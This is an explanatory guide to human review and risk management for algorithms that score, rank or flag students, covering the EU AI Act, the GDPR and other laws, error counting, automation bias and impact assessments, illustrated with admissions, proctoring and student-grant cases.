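# Human review and risk management for algorithms that support decisions about students

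## What these algorithms do, and where a person can step in

Algorithmic decision support is software whose score, rank, flag or recommendation feeds into a decision about a student. Schools, universities, exam bodies and student finance agencies use it to choose applicants, mark work, look for cheating, predict who will struggle and pick grants to check. The output is what the software produces about one case before anyone acts on it. The reviewer is the member of staff who sees the output and can check it, change it or decide against it. A human intervention is any point at which a person can do one of those things or stop the software altogether. Institutions tend to present human intervention as the safeguard against wrong outputs, but it works as one only if a person can find the wrong output, change it and leave the student better off.

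### What the software produces

Virginia Tech used to have two people score each short essay in an admissions application. In autumn 2025, an AI model replaced one of them. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* that a second person steps in when the model's score and the human reader's differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale.

*Education and vocational training*, a European Commission list of examples under the EU AI Act, describes marking software that evaluates tests and proposes grades that count towards a final result. It also describes a program that monitors online exams through facial recognition, keystrokes and the student's screen, and flags behaviour that may be cheating.

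Student support tools make predictions. A college might use attendance and first-term marks to predict who will fail, so that a tutor can call those students in time. McConvey and Guha (2024) studied the data and algorithms in use at a public college in Ontario, and describe public higher education as increasingly reliant on algorithmic decisions.

In student finance, an agency may use software to choose which grant holders to investigate for fraud. Software can also find students who are missing out on aid. According to Gecker, Georgia Tech has tested a tool that identifies low-income students who qualify for a federal grant without knowing it. A mistake in a fraud check is more serious than a mistake by this tool, because the student faces an investigation rather than an unnecessary email.

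The form of the output affects what a reviewer can do with it. A score is a number, and a flag marks a case for attention, often because its score reached a cut-off. For example, the Dutch student finance agency scored students from 0 to 180 on the risk that they were wrongly drawing a grant for living away from home, and treated everyone at 60 or above as high risk. Students just under 60 did not get this label, though they may hardly have differed from students at 60.

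A rank is awkward to correct because it is relative to other people. If a course has 200 places, moving one applicant from 201st to 200th pushes somebody else out. A recommendation, such as "place this student in the intermediate class", gives the reviewer nothing to check it against unless it comes with reasons.

These algorithms don't have to use machine learning, in which software derives weights from past cases. For example, *Indication type of tuition fees higher education*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a decision tree that checks whether a student already holds a degree at this level and whether they meet the nationality condition. If the student has no such degree and meets the condition, the tree gives "statutory" fees. Otherwise it gives the institution's own fees, which are often higher.

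The Dutch agency that checked students' grants used a rule like that. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the rule's score was based on three facts: type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The agency scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023. Although the rule was easy to read, its unequal effect on students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years.

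The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), likewise covers systems with predefined rules as well as AI. So the same questions apply to a points table in a spreadsheet, a trained model and a large language model that marks essays.

### Four points at which people act

People first step in when they write the rules, before any student's case arrives. They choose which data the software may use, where the cut-off lies, and which outputs go to a person. That last choice sets the routing threshold, such as Virginia Tech's two-point gap. A change to the rules applies to every student at once, and writing them is sometimes the only human judgement in the process. According to the Algorithm Register, a Dutch tool matches college enrolments with social assistance records using rules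 that people devised, with no human intervention in the match itself. The municipality then decides whether to act on a match.

The second point where a person can step in is the individual case. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a gate and a switch. At a gate, no decision comes out until a person acts, as when a lecturer has to confirm each proposed mark. With a switch, the decision goes out by default but a person can stop or change it, as when marks reach students after 48 hours unless the lecturer objects. The difference becomes clear when the lecturer is ill, because the student has to wait at a gate but with a switch receives whatever mark the software produced.

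A person can also monitor the system as a whole by reviewing a month of decisions together, or a sample of them. This can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as applicants from one college scoring ten points lower than their grades would suggest. If an exam board reviews all the marks before releasing them, it can still correct them. Baum and Laux note that a review in the following term can only shape later decisions; the students already affected gain nothing unless the board reopens their cases.

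The fourth point comes after the decision, when a student challenges it. The challenge has to reach somebody with the power to change the result. In the tuition fee example, the agency sends the data behind its indication so that the student and the institution can both check them. However, the student cannot lodge an objection with the agency, because the institution makes the decision and may deviate from the indication. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a different person should re-examine the case. It also argues that few complaints are weak evidence of few errors, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them.

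Much of the literature describes these positions in relation to a loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Other writers define these terms differently, so it is safer to ask what happens to the student if the person does nothing.

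### One applicant with a wrong score

Suppose Marta applies for a nursing course. Software scores each application out of 100, and the university interviews everyone with 60 or more. Marta gets 52 when she should get 64, because the software does not recognise the old course code for chemistry on her transcript and gives her none of the 12 points she earned for it.

To verify the score, a reviewer compares it with evidence that does not come from the algorithm, in this case the chemistry grade on the transcript. The software's own breakdown ("science: 0 of 12") cannot verify the score because it is based on the same misreading.

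To adjust the score, the reviewer changes it from 52 to 64. Marta gets her interview, and any later steps that use the score will use the corrected one.

To override the output, the reviewer invites her despite it. Her total of 52 stays on file, which may be harmless or may hurt her again in March, when the university ranks interviewed applicants for a bursary. Overriding is better suited to a different case, where the software added correctly but the total misses something, such as a year of serious illness.

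Then the reviewer notices that every transcript from Marta's college uses the old code, and 40 applicants come from there. Correcting only Marta's score would leave the other 39 wrong. The right response is to stop using the scores until someone repairs the software. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls this "stop-the-line" authority and recommends that staff be able to use it without fear of reprisal.

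Reviewers have to verify an algorithm's output before adjusting or overriding it, because either change can do damage. For example, a reviewer who lowers a correct score of 64 on a hunch introduces an error.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 students sit an online exam and 20 of them cheat. A monitoring tool flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 honest students.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
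| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Did not cheat | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 49 honest students who were flagged are false positives, and the two cheats who were not flagged are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

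Reviewers can easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. If a seller truthfully advertises a false positive rate of 5%, a reviewer may conclude that a flagged student is 95% likely to have cheated, when nearly three in four flagged students did nothing wrong. Precision depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 students had cheated, the same tool would catch 180 and wrongly flag 40, and its precision would be 82%. Precision measured in a trial with many cheats is therefore a poor guide to precision in an ordinary exam.

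Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The tool classifies 949 of 1,000 students correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly. Google similarly warns developers that when only 1% of cases are positive, a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature that is closely correlated with a protected one. The Dutch grant rule contained no field for migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that the rule nevertheless put an 18-year-old vocational student living near home under suspicion sooner than a 22-year-old at a distant university. Holstege and colleagues grouped the 2014 students by the three facts in the rule. The rule labelled 50% of one group as high risk, and an estimated 41% of that group had a non-European migration background. In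 the group with the fewest high-risk labels (3%), the estimate was 10%. An official with one file open could not have seen this pattern, because each file would have shown a young student living near home, which matched the rule's criteria.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose an invigilator reviewing the recordings of the 49 honest students who were flagged would clear 45 without seeing the flags, but only 30 with the flags on screen from the start. Seeing the flags first would then deny 15 students a fair review. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

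### "A human makes the final decision"

Institutions often respond to concerns about such tools by saying that a person is involved. In the Algorithm Register, the municipality of Utrecht describes an algorithm used in primary school enrolment as only a source of information for an employee, who then takes the right next step. Gecker reported that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, after criticism of its use of AI on applicants' essays, stated on its website that extensively trained human evaluators assess every application. Both statements may be true, but neither establishes whether the person could disagree with the algorithm.

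A reviewer needs both evidence and time to check the software's output. If Marta's reviewer sees the 52 and a summary by the same software but not the transcript, the reviewer cannot discover the chemistry grade. A reviewer with six hours for 90 files has four minutes for each. If finding and reading a transcript takes ten minutes, most transcripts will go unread, whatever the policy requires.

It is harder to tell from outside whether reviewers have the authority to change a decision. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that an external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Staff in Polish job centres had a formal right to override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, but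 some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Reviewers who can override an algorithm may still have reasons not to check its output. During Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by matching income records, targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many staff passed notices on without proper review. The EDPS, following earlier academic work, therefore lists "fitting intentions" among its conditions for effective oversight, along with the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, and real freedom to override.

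Review is nominal when a person formally decides but could not in practice have reached or acted on a different conclusion. It is effective when the person could have, and students get better decisions as a result. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the nominal kind "fictional human oversight" and proposes testing reviewers' actual power instead of recording their presence. Baum and Laux argue that a person at a gate who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. On their account, a well-prepared person with a switch may protect students better than an inattentive one at a gate.

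Even an effective reviewer should not have to correct a system often. If a third of the scores on Marta's course needed correcting by hand, adding reviewers would be the wrong remedy. The EDPS treats such frequent intervention as a sign of deficient design, and says an organisation should not use the system until it has dealt with the risks.

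## What the law requires of human review

Two European laws treat a human reviewer like Marta's differently. Under the EU AI Act, a university has the same duties whether or not a person reviews the score before a decision is made. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the strictest rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person really makes the decision. A university therefore has to work through each law separately.

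### Finding the duties that apply

The most detailed guide to the AI Act's categories is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy, a compliance blog, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2027 as the deadline. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

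An institution can find its duties in this order:

1. Write down what the output decides. "Chooses who gets an interview" is more useful than "admissions support", because the duties depend on the use.
2. Check for a ban. The Act forbids AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An exam monitor that reads guilt from a student's face is unlawful however many invigilators review its flags.
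3. Decide whether the software is an AI system. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission notes that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition. The Dutch grant rule, a points table that people wrote in full, may well do so.
4. Look for the use in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.
5. Check whether an exemption applies, and whether profiling rules it out.
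6. Establish who is the provider (the body that develops the system or places it on the market) and who is the deployer (the body that uses it).
7. Check the dates, which the EU changed in July 2026.
8. Apply data protection law whatever the earlier answers were. The GDPR covers a spreadsheet as well as a trained model.

### The four education uses

Point 3 of Annex III lists four uses in education. The European Commission gives examples of tools that are high-risk, tools that are not on the list, and tools that are on the list but exempt.

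| Use | High-risk | Outside the list | Listed but exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Admission and assignment | Evaluating applications; deciding scholarship eligibility | Chatbot that explains entry requirements | Indexing and translating application files |
| (b) Evaluating learning outcomes | Proposing grades that count towards a final result | Pronunciation feedback that only the learner uses | Averaging marks that teachers gave |
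| (c) Assessing the right level of education | Recommending a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Course suggestions for the student's own use | Drafting questions for a teacher's own assessment |
| (d) Monitoring cheating during tests | Analysing behaviour in an online exam | Checking homework for plagiarism | Confirming a candidate's identity |

Some serious decisions fall outside the list. Under the draft, use (d) covers only supervised tests, so it excludes software that flags a take-home essay as copied, although that accusation may be as serious as one of cheating in an exam. The draft also places learning analytics platforms, which track students' engagement and give teachers insights, outside use (b). A prediction that a student will fail is therefore probably not high-risk if a tutor only uses it to offer help. It could become high-risk under use (c) if the college uses it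 to move the student to a lower-level course.

Student finance can come under two headings. The draft counts automated scholarship checks as use (a), and a separate entry in Annex III covers eligibility for essential public benefits, which may include student grants.

### Exemptions, and why profiling defeats them

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider itself judges whether the system qualifies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, reduced the information that providers must register about exempt systems, but providers still have to document their reasoning and enter the systems in an EU database.

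In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly. Software that files an application under "undergraduate" performs a procedural task, but software that gives the applicant 52 out of 100 does not, because a score or ranking affects the assessment itself. A specific recommendation about an applicant's case does not count as preparatory work either. A provider cannot qualify for an exemption by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

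The exemptions do not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting students by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict who will drop out is. Most tools that score students profile them, so a provider usually cannot claim an exemption by arguing that its score is "only preparatory".

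One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with that rule. An invigilator suspects a student of cheating during an online test and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The draft exempts this tool on the grounds that it improves the result of a finished human activity. But a suspicion is hardly a finished activity, and evaluating someone's behaviour for signs of cheating looks like profiling. An institution would be unwise to rely on the example before the final version appears.

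According to the European Commission, a provider cannot lower a listed system's classification simply by requiring human review, although review can help show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. The draft treats class placement tools as high-risk even though teachers may override their recommendations.

### When a university becomes the provider

A lecturer might paste exam answers into a general-purpose chatbot and use the marks it proposes. If the chatbot's maker presents it as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat marking as part of its intended purpose, and the maker would have the provider's duties. The maker would still have those duties if its terms of service excluded high-risk uses but its advertising promoted them.

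If the original provider of a system has clearly and consistently excluded high-risk uses, a university that adopts it for one may become the provider by changing its purpose. The university would then need technical documentation for a model it did not build, and could have no right to obtain it. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the original provider normally has to help a new one with documents and access, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

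### What reviewers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure (activemind.legal, copy of Article 14).

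This list does not include verification. A reviewer could understand the scoring software, know about automation bias and have an override button, and still not have Marta's transcript. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a failed exam or a rejected application.

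The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* fills part of the gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not define "support", but the word can reasonably include access to the transcript and time to read it. Only the university can supply these, because a software company does not set the admissions office's workload.

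Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use. The loss of chemistry points by the 40 applicants from Marta's college might meet that test, since it affects their access to education. A university must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A university that is a public authority must also register its use of the system.

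Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A university that keeps them only that long could delete the record of a March decision in September, leaving nothing to check if the applicant complains in October. The retention period should therefore be at least as long as the time allowed for appeals.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty applies even when a member of staff makes the final decision.

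Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It binds public bodies and private ones that provide public services, which will include many schools and universities. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, who may be harmed and how, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, a deployer can reuse or refer to relevant parts of its GDPR data protection impact assessment.

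Before the Omnibus, providers and deployers of any AI system had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Omnibus instead requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this as a less strict obligation. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training.

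Another amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Dutch agency's rule did not include migration background, so checking the rule's effects on students with that background required data from elsewhere. The amendment permits such checks for AI systems but does not require them.

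### The right to an explanation, and the dates

*Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

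AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that this right may add little to the one in the GDPR. It is still useful for students, because it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an output. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, holds that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. Telling Marta that "software contributed to the assessment" would not meet that standard, whereas telling her that she received 0 of 12 points for science would let her find the error.

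The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules but left some dates alone.

| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on inferring emotions in education; AI literacy duty | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the text |
| Classification, human oversight, deployer duties and rights assessment for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

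The law does not make clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 or only from December 2027. *Article 113*, as amended, sets the earlier date as the general starting date, and its exceptions do not include Article 86. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A university could argue that it has nothing to explain until then. A student could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The cautious course is therefore to give explanations now.

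The Act exempts some older systems from its high-risk duties and gives others more time to comply. For example, if a private university starts using a ranking tool in September 2027, the duties will not apply to that tool unless its design later changes significantly. Older tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The GDPR makes no exception for older tools.

### When a score is itself the decision

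Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give university admissions as an example of a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble states that solely automated decisions with such effects should not concern a child.

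Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". When Ofqual standardised grades in 2020, it said that no automated decision-making took place because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The teachers had supplied predicted grades and rankings but could not change how the algorithm used them. Under the stricter test in the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply automated results without any influence on them.

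The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. An institution that claims its reviewers make the decisions should therefore be ready to prove it.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a bank loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the referring court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation, because the bank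 made the decision but only SCHUFA could explain the score.

An admissions company that sells applicant scores to universities could be in SCHUFA's position. The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to admissions would extend it, but the problem is the same if universities almost always reject applicants with low scores. The court did not specify what percentage of cases amounts to drawing strongly on a score.

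In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that people are entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Giving them a complicated formula does not meet this requirement.

### Other tests of meaningful involvement

The law firm DLA Piper sees the AI Act and data protection law converging on the same practical expectations for human intervention. Laws elsewhere differ more on what happens when that intervention fails.

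The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and organisations judging this must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Since February 2026, organisations have been freer to automate significant decisions, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health information. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. British students are therefore now protected mainly by these rights after a decision is made, rather than by the earlier general prohibition.

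California's test is more concrete. Under privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Without such a person, the software counts as automated decision-making technology when a business uses it for a significant decision, such as admission, the award of credentials, suspension or expulsion. Businesses that already use it this way have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties such as giving notice beforehand and, with exceptions, letting people opt out.

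These rules come from a consumer privacy law that covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. They do not cover the University of California, the state's community colleges, public schools or non-profit universities such as Stanford, which together educate most of the state's students. They may cover a for-profit college or a company that handles students' data for its own purposes.

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance for consultation that groups questions for organisations under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The questions include whether the screen steers reviewers towards acceptance and whether time pressure prevents a proper assessment. The guidance creates no new legal test, but it is the most useful of the three for designing a review because it deals with the conditions in which reviewers work.

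Colorado's 2024 AI law covered decisions about educational enrolment and opportunities, and gave people a right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law planned to start in January 2027. Many published summaries describe the 2024 version, so a Colorado college should work from the current statute.

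South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" AI includes AI used to evaluate students in early childhood, primary and secondary education, but that entry does not cover universities. Operators of high-impact AI must manage risks, provide explanations and arrange human supervision. These duties apply to those who develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so they may not apply to a school that only uses a tool it bought. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

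### An example: staff read only the top half

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 300 places on a course. An algorithm trained on past students' results ranks the applicants, staff read the top 1,000 files, and the university rejects the other 1,000 unread. The university states on its website that "admissions staff make all final decisions".

Under the AI Act, the tool falls within use (a). It ranks people by evaluating their likely performance, which is profiling, so no exemption applies. Once the duties apply, the university will need overseers who can override the ranking in any particular case, but it has assigned nobody to review cases in the lower half.

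Under the GDPR, the 1,000 unread rejections are solely automated decisions with a significant effect. Staff chose the halfway cut-off as a general rule, but nobody considered the individual applicants. The university therefore needs one of the three exceptions. It might argue that automated sifting is necessary for entering into a contract with the students it admits. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated sifting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. But reading 1,000 files at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or about 33 hours for each of five readers, and a university would struggle to argue that this is impossible.

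The upper half is harder to judge. Suppose staff admit 300 people, and 290 of them were in the algorithm's top 300. Staff may have followed the ranking, or they may have read every file carefully and agreed with it. To tell which, a regulator would need to know whether staff had the full files, how long they spent on each one, and what happened when somebody disagreed with the algorithm. If an outside company produced the ranking and staff drew strongly on it, the company could also be responsible under the reasoning in SCHUFA.

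In the UK, the university would not need one of the three exceptions if it used no sensitive data. It would have to tell the 1,000 applicants about the automated decision and offer them human intervention. In California, a for-profit university would be using automated decision-making technology on the lower half. It might not have to offer an opt-out, because the rules exempt admissions tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the course, work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. A public university in California would have no obligations under these rules.

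A university could comply with the law and still leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 rejected applicants would have won a place if somebody had read their file. If 5% of those rejected ask for a review, and the 40 are no more likely to ask than the rest, the university would correct about two cases. If staff instead read a random 100 of the rejected files, they would expect to find four. Reading the sample would take 17 hours and still leave 36 people wrongly rejected, but staff would learn that the ranking is failing, and the university could then read the remaining files before sending any decisions. The laws discussed here do not specifically require such a sample.

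### Do these duties legitimise weak tools?

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that human oversight rules can make matters worse. People often cannot do what the rules expect. The rules still reassure the public, so agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend, and the reviewer takes the blame when the tool fails. Green proposes instead that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

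Defenders of the duties can reply that institutions used weak tools long before any law required oversight, as the Dutch student finance agency did. Students and regulators can enforce a duty to keep logs, inform students and suspend a risky system, whereas a university with no such duty can stay silent. The records may also reveal a bad tool. DLA Piper advises organisations to record overrides and analyse patterns of disagreement.

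Green's objection is strongest against laws that lift protections once a person is involved. Under Article 22 and the British and Californian rules, an institution benefits from claiming that its review is meaningful, and outsiders can rarely check whether this is true. The AI Act does not create that incentive, because adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification. But the Act addresses only part of the objection. A university must describe its oversight measures in the rights assessment, but Articles 26 and 27 do not expressly require it to test whether its reviewers catch errors before relying on those reviewers.

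## Assessing the risks and choosing the controls before use

A university can test whether its reviewers catch a tool's errors only if it knows which errors to expect. In an impact assessment, written before anyone uses the tool, the university lists those errors, estimates how many students each would affect and assigns someone to prevent each one. It should complete the assessment early enough that it can still decide not to use the tool.

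### Working through an assessment

Suppose a college admits 1,000 students a year to courses that include maths. It is considering software that uses school grades and a short timed test to recommend whether each student should join the standard class or a foundation class that takes an extra term.

The assessment starts with the decision and who would be harmed if it were wrong. A capable student sent to the foundation class loses a term and perhaps pays extra fees, while a weaker student sent to the standard class may fail it. The college will notice the failures in its exam results, but a capable student who passes the foundation class easily looks like a success there, so staff will have to look for these students in other ways.

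The college then lists the ways the software could be wrong. Research for the Dutch human rights council suggests some that are easy to overlook. DutchNews' *Human rights council warns algorithms in schools can be biased* (2024) reports that systems may misjudge children with ADHD or dyslexia, and may still label children "weak" after they have improved. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, a system may also work less well for pupils who use different words from the group on which its developers trained it.

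For the maths software, the completed assessment might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Students at risk | Control | Owner | Stop if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad data: the software treats foreign grades as missing | 60 | A tutor places all 60 | Admissions manager | It scores any file with missing grades |
| Proxy: the time limit penalises students with dyslexia | 80 | Take speed out of the score | Head of maths | Tutors disagree with more than 4 of the 80 results |
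| Small group: few past students came from vocational courses | 12 | Tutors place them without the software | Head of maths | It issues a recommendation for any of them |
| Changed population: schools taught a new syllabus this year | Up to 1,000 | Compare 100 results with tutors' own placements | Data analyst | Tutors disagree with more than 10 of the 100 |
| Misuse: staff move borderline students to fill a class | 50 | A tutor approves each move | Registrar | Anyone moves a student without approval |

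The college can estimate the number of errors with a trial. Suppose tutors place 100 randomly chosen students on the basis of their schoolwork, without seeing the software's recommendations, and the software differs from their placements for 6 of them. If the tutors are right, that suggests about 60 wrong recommendations among 1,000 students, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 125. The college would learn almost nothing from the trial about the 12 vocational students, since a random 100 would include only about one of them on average, so tutors need to read all 12 files.

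The owner of a risk must be able to act when the stopping condition is met. A registrar who needs the supplier's permission to switch the software off does not really own the risk. The college should also set the stopping conditions before launch, because by September it will have built a timetable around the recommendations, and staff will have a strong reason to explain away a bad figure.

### What three instruments ask about the reviewer

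The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. In it, the organisation describes and justifies the processing, assesses the risks and sets out its safeguards. Under the EU's 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, it should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage. An organisation could meet this requirement by recording that a tutor approves each placement, even if the tutor has two minutes per student and no schoolwork to review.

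The Dutch Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA) goes further by guiding a discussion among staff with different roles about the purpose of an algorithm, its data, the use of its output and the rights at stake. Participants have to say what part people play in decisions based on the output, what enables those people to decide responsibly, and whether there are enough qualified staff. To answer these questions, a college would have to count its tutors' hours. But the IAMA does not require a trial to test whether the tutors catch errors.

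Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. It must remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain and give deployers the information they need. Human review is therefore mainly for risks that better design could not remove. The provider has to consider what knowledge and training to expect of a deployer's staff, but it cannot know how many tutors a particular college will have available in September.

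A sensible approach is to add the IAMA's questions about people to the DPIA and ask the provider for its Article 9 test results. Dutch public bodies want a similar combination. In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) studied software that selects people or files for closer attention. Most of the bodies they interviewed carry out DPIAs, and increasingly IAMAs, but struggle to work out how the two relate to each other. An interviewee at one body thought its three-year DPIA cycle was too slow for such tools.

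### What each control can and cannot catch

Removing a feature works when that feature causes the error. For example, taking speed out of the maths score helps students whom the time limit penalises. Removing a feature works badly when other features act as proxies for it, as the Dutch student grant rule showed.

Restricting use protects students for whom nobody has tested the software, such as the 12 from vocational courses, but it does nothing for the other 988. The college also needs another way to place the 12, or they will wait longer than everyone else.

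Two-person approval can catch slips and personal prejudice if the second person judges the recommendation independently. If each tutor misses 40% of wrong recommendations, two tutors working independently would both miss 16%. If the second tutor sees the first one's signature and the same one-page summary, the pair may still miss close to 40%. An interviewee told Drouen and colleagues that reviewers need a very high level of knowledge for this "four-eyes" principle to be meaningful.

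The college needs a manual fallback, meaning a way to make the decision without the software, to be able to stop using the software. The fallback does not detect errors. Placing 1,000 students by hand at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, so the college should know in advance who would do it and have tried the procedure on a few files.

Supplier duties matter most after an update. A contract could require 30 days' notice of any change and let the college run its 100 trial files through the new version first. This would reveal changed recommendations only if somebody runs the files. A single school may have little bargaining power. Computable reports that information about how systems work is often limited and that large technology companies can make schools dependent on their products. The human rights council suggests that schools work together to build expertise and set criteria for suppliers.

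Some public bodies add randomly chosen cases to those their software selects for review. Reviewers who see only suspicious cases may come to expect wrongdoing, and random cases correct that impression. They also show what the software misses. At one Dutch body, advisers cannot see a client's score or whether the client was added at random. This keeps the score from prejudicing them, but they also cannot spot a faulty score.

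It is hard to say how common such measures are. Of the 50 bodies that answered Drouen and colleagues' question about whether they used automated risk selection, 22% said they did and 10% did not know. Only 36 of the 86 bodies approached completed the full questionnaire, so the researchers treat its results as indicative. All eleven bodies they interviewed review their tools periodically in some form, but most have no built-in check for discriminatory effects, and only a few add random cases. Nearly all said they had meaningful human intervention, but the researchers did not test this in practice.

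One body wanted no more than half of its selections to prove correct, because a higher share would suggest too narrow a focus on certain groups. This is a doubtful safeguard, since a tool can be wrong half the time and still concentrate its mistakes on one group.

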